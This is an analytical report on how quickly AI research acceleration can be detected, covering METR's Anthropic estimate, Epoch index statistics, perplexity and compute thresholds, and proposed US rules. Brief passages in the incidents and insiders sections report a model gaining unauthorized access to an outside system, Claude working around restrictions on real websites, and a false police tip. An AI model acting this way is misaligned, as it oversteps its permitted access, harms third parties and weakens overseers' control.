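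News of METR's estimate spread within hours of its publication on November 5, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence from the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate from benchmark scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

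### How much do insiders know?

Staff can feel that a new model is better without knowing how much faster the whole company is improving. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but they disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. METR says its evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret the redacted evidence.

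Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Models improve partly because companies use more training compute, which AI is not speeding up in the same way, so Cotra estimates that methods must progress two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their labor and their computing power matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labor because good ideas also become harder to find.

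That is close to the employees' figure, but neither number is reliable. Cotra's depends on a very simple model of research, and the employees voted by adding emoji to a message. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Better tests would help, but Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to register further improvement, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Staff can also miss things that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model that gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January, which the company did not discover until August.

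Staff notice a model's obvious abilities at once, but they understand the consequences less well. If a decisive advance worked by speeding up research, staff could use it daily for months before anyone at the company knew how large its effect was.

### Surprised forecasters

The people who study AI progress most closely were even further behind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also found that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario written by their own organization, the AI Futures Project.

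Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised by METR's result. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, so an attentive reader could have anticipated much of the result. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That several experts did not anticipate the result suggests they discounted what the company said about itself. Doing so is reasonable when a company profits from looking impressive, but here it delayed recognition of the advance.

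Outsiders probably noticed the faster progress in less than the year suggested by METR's start date of October 2025. Nobody could have measured a new trend in its first month, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues assume in one calculation that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026. If so, most of AI's effect was less than six months old when METR reported it.

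### Catching up is not noticing

The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is easier to measure, and people sometimes use it to gauge how quickly the field responds. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), so the lag in a dangerous skill can be longer than the lag in overall scores.

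These figures measure how long developers take to build an equally good model, not how long they take to recognize a better one. Suppose a lab's staff begin using a model in January, the lab releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured gap is three months, but the open-weight model arrived seven months after the capability first existed. The open-weight model's developers may have noticed the lab's model on the day of its release and spent three months catching up, or they may have started in February and reached the same level without learning anything from the lab.

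Researchers can recognize an advance long before they can match it. People who followed AI knew within days of GPT-4's release in March 2023 that it was the best model available. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the first open-weight models of similar ability, came out 16 months later, in July 2024. The delay came from the cost and difficulty of building such a model, so noticing GPT-4 sooner would hardly have shortened it.

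## What monitoring can detect and how soon

Outsiders who want to detect an advance before its developer announces it, or to check the announcement afterward, have to measure whatever models they can access. The best-known measurements track the strongest models, so they are better at revealing a jump at the frontier than at revealing a promising method whose models are still weak.

### One scale for many tests

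The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns results from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A computer then finds the values that best fit the scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both sets. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

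Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see a steep rise between 140 and 160 and little improvement after 170, even if capability grew steadily throughout.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a real example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier and that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on it as recently as early 2026. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the index, which is about 11 months of progress at the recent rate.

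A single index score doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index also leaves out price and speed, and it emphasizes mathematics and reasoning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 on Epoch AI's own tasks, and neither met the organization's standard for an employee.

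METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's horizon fairly well from its index score, and the growth they measured corresponds to a doubling about every four months. METR's older estimate was every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated pace rose to about tenfold a year, so the result depends partly on which tasks are included. The method also becomes expensive as models improve, because it requires paying people to spend days or weeks on each new task.

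### The same model, different scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

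The standard setup is fairer for ranking models, but the adapted one is more informative for judging risk because it draws out abilities that a user with enough skill and patience could also find. Comparing March's score on one setup with November's on the other would exaggerate the speed of progress, although the rise is enormous either way.

Safeguards can lower a score too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused or passed to a weaker model roughly 8% of the tasks in one index. If an evaluator counted those as failures, and they were no harder than the rest, a model able to solve 80% of the tasks would score about 74%. The distortion is worst for dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Most outsiders therefore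 can't measure what the underlying model can do in those fields.

### How soon would a faster pace show?

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose that record scores vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the pace then doubles to 28 points a year. The best scores would gain 14 points a year on the old trend, so they would be two standard deviations, or 6 points, above it after about five months. A single jump of 5 points, equal to about four months of progress at the old pace, would be less than two standard deviations and would not stand out from normal variation.

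How soon a change can be detected depends heavily on the assumed scatter. The 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points around the line. With that figure, a doubling would pass two standard deviations in two months, and a 5-point jump would be obvious at once. Epoch AI's forecast for the next record is less precise because it allows for errors in the scores and the line. Its 90% range is nearly 10 points wide by November 2026, about what a standard deviation of 3 points would give.

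Records also arrive only every seven or eight weeks on average, so progress can speed up some time before a new record reflects it. With about seven records a year and a threshold of two standard deviations, there would be roughly a 15% chance of at least one false alarm each year even if the pace had not changed.

Ho and colleagues tested a more elaborate alarm on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also went off in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. If the pace doubled in 10 out of 100 periods and the alarm caught all ten, it would also go off falsely in about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

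They also ran the alarm on real results and found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. Their threshold was 2, so the alarm narrowly missed one of the largest changes on record. They published this 20 months after the change. In the meantime, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* had argued in 2025 that measured capabilities were not accelerating. It attributed the steep benchmark curves to labs treating popular tests as training goals and paying for new training data that looks practically identical to the test questions.

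Later evidence partly supports both accounts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizons. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately worked to improve models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not focused on those conditions in training. The measure also had only about a year of earlier results, which may have been too few to reveal a change.

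### Claude Fable 5.2's record

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that it scored a record 174. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three earlier models, using the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to records through June.

| Model | Release date | Index score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
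| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

Fable 5.2 scored 6.1 points above the trend line, a level the trend would have reached about five months later. That gap is just over two standard deviations if the scatter around the line is 3 points, and just over five if it is 1.2. The score was also at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range, so the chance of one this high would have been about 5% if the old trend had continued.

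There had been little sign of this in summer. In mid-August no listed model had beaten Fable 5, and the best score was two points below the line. Such a gap is normal because the line keeps rising between records, but it shows how uninformative the public index was when METR was beginning to examine a much faster pace inside Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, available by early October, scored 169, at least two points above the line. Someone who trusted the smaller scatter might have become suspicious then.

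The scores so far don't show whether the pace has changed. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the best score rose 11.5 points in five months, a rate of 27.5 points a year. Either a doubling of the pace since June or a single jump of about 6 points on top of the old trend could explain this rise. If the pace has doubled, the best score should reach about 188 by May 2027, compared with about 181 if progress has returned to its old rate. With a scatter of 3 points, observers would need around five more months to tell which explanation is right.

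Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days, which makes a fluke in one model's score less likely. Epoch AI's revisions could cause a smaller error. It scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in one set of results and 153.1 in the September data, so comparing a new score with an old trend line can be off by about a point.

A trend can also accelerate without any company speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of frontier companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. In the same way, the index would rise faster if a company that had always improved faster took the lead.

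### Measuring research speed inside a lab

A company can measure models that outsiders have never seen, which should make a change visible sooner. METR estimated from Anthropic's own version of the index that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis. A speedup of 1.1 times would be barely noticeable, while 2.9 times would fit almost three years of earlier progress into one.

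One reason for the wide range is that analysts must choose when the faster period began. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that, in Anthropic's earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, progress sped up 1.86-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but 4.28-fold if it came with Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. A late starting date leaves very few models to fit, so one strong model can produce a very steep slope.

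*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But outsiders can't repeat this analysis whenever they like. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

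Counts of work done are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree. AI can easily write 20 lines where a person would have written ten, so much of the increase could be padding. None of these measures would reveal a new method until people inside the lab had used it enough to change the pace of their work.

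### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

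Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If L is the model's average loss per piece of text, its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers the perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7.

A model's loss is a useful warning sign because it changes smoothly and, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling of 100%. Scaling laws predict the loss, so a lab could estimate before a large training run whether the resulting model would cross a limit, which is more notice than any ordinary benchmark gives.

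Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but raised three objections: perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The first objection is hard to answer, since o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. The third follows from it, because a lab at the limit could keep improving its model in ways the limit did not cover.

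A developer could game a measure of prediction loss by making a finished model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without removing any ability that mattered. Even honest labs would get different figures if they split text differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 500. A model that splits the passage into 250 pieces has a loss of 2 per piece and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Labs could fix this discrepancy by measuring loss per character on an agreed, secret text, but they would need other tests to deal with gaming.

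### Incidents as warning signs

Incidents can reveal unexpected problems that no test was designed to find, because benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

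In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic did not discover the January intrusion until August. Incidents like these come to light slowly even when the company has records of everything its model did.

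Haiku 4.5 was also far from the frontier, scoring 143 on the index, almost 20 points below the best public model in July. The false tip was a warning about supervision and about giving models live internet access, but it wasn't evidence for or against a decisive advance. People can agree on what happened in such a case and still disagree about how much it matters, as with Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm.

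A lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring. If evaluators watch 1,000 runs and see nothing go wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 incidents in a million runs.

### A new method while its models are weak

Suppose a small group invents a method that reaches a given level of capability with a hundredth of the compute that the best existing methods need. The group's first model is about as good as LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which scores 96 on the index.

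| Measurement | Would it reveal the method? |
|---|---|
| Best score on the index | No, because the model is 78 points below the record |
| Time horizon | No, because it would fail nearly all the longer tasks |
| Capability for a given amount of compute | Yes, if the group reports its compute and enough test results |
| Perplexity for a given amount of compute | Yes, if the method predicts text |
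| Research speed inside labs | No, until a lab adopts the method |
| Incidents | Almost certainly not |

Ho and colleagues have already made the third of these measurements. They write a model's capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute, k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of its method and data. Among models with the highest b at any time, the compute needed for a given capability fell about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. A hundredfold saving would therefore equal about two years of ordinary progress, with a range of 15 months to four years, and would stand out clearly however weak the model was.

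But some uninteresting models would stand out too, so somebody would have to check each case. A model can score very well for its size because it was trained to imitate a stronger model or because its training data included the test questions. Ho and colleagues left out models trained by imitation for this reason. The formula also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, so if the gain grew with compute, the first small model might look ordinary. Signals from papers, such as the share of abstracts that dispute an old approach, would appear only after other researchers had become interested.

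The method that Byrnes expects would be even harder to detect, because it might not predict text and so would have no perplexity to measure. A test like ARC-AGI-3 suits it better, because a system can do well by learning quickly, without training on much text. In March 2026, a toy program that solved 20% of those environments would have beaten every frontier model and attracted attention immediately. By November, the same result would have been 50 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and only someone who compared the program's score with its tiny size would have had a reason to investigate it.

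## What a delay means for rules triggered by AI progress

A governance trigger protects people only if they can respond before a new capability does harm or spreads too widely to control. After a decisive advance, somebody has to notice it, verify that it is real, decide what to do and then do it. If these steps take n, v, d and a months, and harm or wide spread comes after T months, the trigger works only if

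n + v + d + a < T.

Preparation can shorten the later steps, but it can't recover the time lost before anyone notices.

### The time budget

Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how long each step takes. Anthropic's mid-August risk report covered the models the company had on July 15, so outsiders could read its assessment after about a month. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on November 5, almost three months after the report came out.

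New laws take longer. Members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and it was still not law in early December. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Once a law passes, agencies need time to apply it. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

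Officials can act much faster with powers they already have. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

| Step | Months with a new law | Months with an existing power | Months with an existing power and a two-year recognition lag |
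|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Verify | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | More than 4 | A few days | A few days |
| Act | 18 | A few days | A few days |
| **Total** | **More than 26** | **About 4** | **About 27** |

One possible deadline for a government to act is the time that open-weight models take to match the best public models, which is about three months overall and six to seven months in cybersecurity. A law written after the advance would come more than a year and a half too late. A government using a legal power it already has would meet the cybersecurity deadline but not the three-month one.

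With a two-year lag, faster verification hardly helps, because the first step alone takes several times as long as the time available. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it would also have dropped to about a twelfth of its original level by then.

That comparison is a little unfair, because rivals can't deliberately copy an advance they haven't recognized. A two-year lag in recognition would probably delay widespread use too. The danger would then come mainly from the first users, such as a company that kept the method secret, and the deadline would depend on how careful they were.

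The four-month figure could also be too optimistic, because Anthropic and METR were looking for a change they had defined in advance. An unfamiliar method could take longer to verify.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold seems to avoid the problem of recognizing an advance late, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and nobody has to judge whether the resulting model is important.

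The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

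On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). An incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because of this threshold.

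backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training. Someone replied there that the strongest models, such as Fable, could still have used more.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A tenfold lower threshold would offset only about two years of progress if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, and about one year if it falls ninefold.

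A decisive method could use up that margin at once. If it cut the necessary compute a hundredfold, a model that used to take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold. The method Byrnes expects would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the American ones.

Compute limits would work better if the next method's gains grew with compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the cap. Using figures from Gundlach and colleagues, it estimates that better algorithms brought a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A cap would therefore also hold back much of the progress in algorithms, making restrictions on research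 less necessary.

By the same reasoning, a plan that tried to slow research while letting training runs grow would be hard to enforce, because larger runs make good methods easier to find.

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains. Kaplan therefore wants labs to also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

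### Capability thresholds

Company safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which tie precautions to a stated capability. These commitments save time because the company has already decided what to do, but somebody still has to establish that a model has the capability.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already met it.

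This disagreement is hard to settle because progress at 1.97 times the old rate is about as dangerous as progress at twice the old rate, but only the second meets the threshold. METR's estimates were also far too uncertain to distinguish the two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a private August report that the true figure might exceed two, but that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

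A company could instead promise to act as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Under such a rule, the private wording in August would have required action. The company would also take unnecessary precautions more often.

Reviews can be out of date by the time they appear. On May 8, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review came out.

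Precautions can also fail after a company adopts them. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, and revised its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is. The company had not noticed the gap at the time. An if-then commitment therefore needs regular checks that the promised safeguard is working.

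### Access, evaluators and reports

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice, though it notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants testing to be mandatory.

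Thirty days is enough to run tests that evaluators have already prepared, but not to investigate something unfamiliar. METR spent 78 days examining the pace of research at Anthropic, and outsiders needed about two months to establish which of Mythos's hacking abilities were new.

A rule that takes effect shortly before a model's release also misses models that a company keeps internal. On December 4, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If Anthropic never released the August model, a right of access before release would never apply to it.

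Evaluators who work inside labs could see such models much earlier. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun to give some outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the White House has recommended similar steps for the industry. But evaluators may be unable to share what they learn, as the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic showed. A law could let evaluators confidentially show a regulator the evidence redacted from public reports, which would inform officials while protecting trade secrets. Officials would still know nothing about a small group where no evaluator worked.

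Reporting duties help only after somebody discovers a problem. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours. Anthropic did not discover the January intrusion until August, so neither time limit would have started to run before then. The duties also cover only incidents, so they would not require a lab to report a training method that cut its costs tenfold.

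### A waiting period between models

In November 2026, Amodei proposed that a lab wait before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. This would give staff and evaluators time to study the model before it affected the pace of research. If METR's 78-day study of Anthropic had started on the first day of such a wait, a 60-day wait would have ended 18 days before the study did, and a 90-day wait would have left 12 days to act.

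Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Critics doubt that such waits would slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

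Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project.

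The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. One 14-day wait per generation would add only 84 days in total, and less if useful research continued during the waits.

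The wording of the rule matters as much for recognition as the length of the wait. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to judge whether a new model qualifies. If the wait applied to every new model, labs could skip that judgment but would have to hold back many harmless improvements. Neither version would cover a promising method whose first models were weak.

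### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
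| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with late recognition, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt work almost as soon as the bill passed. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but they call the 18-month wait for most other measures its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Cotra calculates that if AI's acceleration of research compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which is shorter than that wait.

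Some of the 18 months would go to necessary work. In June, OpenAI proposed a regulatory framework of its own, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized it for focusing far more on overriding state law than on how to measure models, set thresholds or find qualified assessors. Even if Congress passed a trigger quickly, there might be nobody able to tell when a model had met it. Government could start training assessors and developing tests before any bill passes.

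### A policy for each view

If Christiano is right that competitors will spot an advance within months, if-then commitments may be enough. Companies and governments would need to agree on thresholds in advance, place evaluators in the main labs and give officials the power to act within days. If they took a month to notice an advance and another to verify it, they could meet even a three-month deadline. Most of these powers don't yet exist, so this policy also requires early action, but the most burdensome restrictions can wait until they are needed.

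If useful methods are delayed mostly by inadequate computers or data, governments could pay researchers to retest shelved methods at several scales each time the largest affordable training run grows tenfold. The tests might reveal that a method works better at larger scales before a frontier lab exploits it. Limits on training compute would also be more effective in that case, because they would restrict the resource that makes such methods powerful.

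If researchers are slow to recognize a decisive advance, safeguards have to be in place before they do. Labs would have to secure their models and monitor AI agents even when nothing unusual seemed to be happening. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen every order, which helps whether or not anyone knows that a new AI system can design a pathogen. Liability applies once harm has occurred, even if nobody recognized the advance beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient, since companies' incentives still don't match the public interest. A company also can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

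Lifland goes further and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China to slow down. If that failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland also prefers capping the compute used for AI research over rules that depend on judging each model's safety. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

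Byrnes expects none of these rules to help much if the next method needs very little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that knowing the location of every giant data center would help governments only slightly, since so many small groups could do without one. Governments would instead have to regulate research on toy models, which he thinks is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

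He also worries that campaigns against language models could help people trying to replace them with something more dangerous. His timetable is a reason to prioritize early safety research over new rules, because an 18-month rulemaking process that began at the first impressive result would take most or all of the time he expects before superintelligence.

Even a less extreme version of his argument is a problem for compute-based agreements. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use those algorithms.

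### False alarms and incumbents

Acting on weak evidence means sometimes acting on false alarms. Suppose one alarm in four is real, roughly the best that the statistical test of AI progress achieved in the earlier example. If a precaution imposes a burden C and would prevent harm H when the alarm is real, it is worth taking when H is more than four times C. If it would prevent only half the harm, H must be more than eight times C.

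Extra testing or a short wait can therefore make sense on evidence that wouldn't justify halting a company's work. If four alarms each led to a 14-day wait and three were false, the false alarms would add six weeks of delay, as long as the pretraining delay Amodei called substantial. A lab would lose much less ground to competitors if every lab had to wait, though the public would still receive useful products later. Early rules can also outlast their purpose, so lawmakers could give a threshold an expiry date or require regular review.

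Another objection is that triggers favor incumbents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The concern is reasonable because a large company can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over far more revenue than a new competitor can. Under a licensing rule, an incumbent would also keep selling its existing products while a competitor waited for approval.

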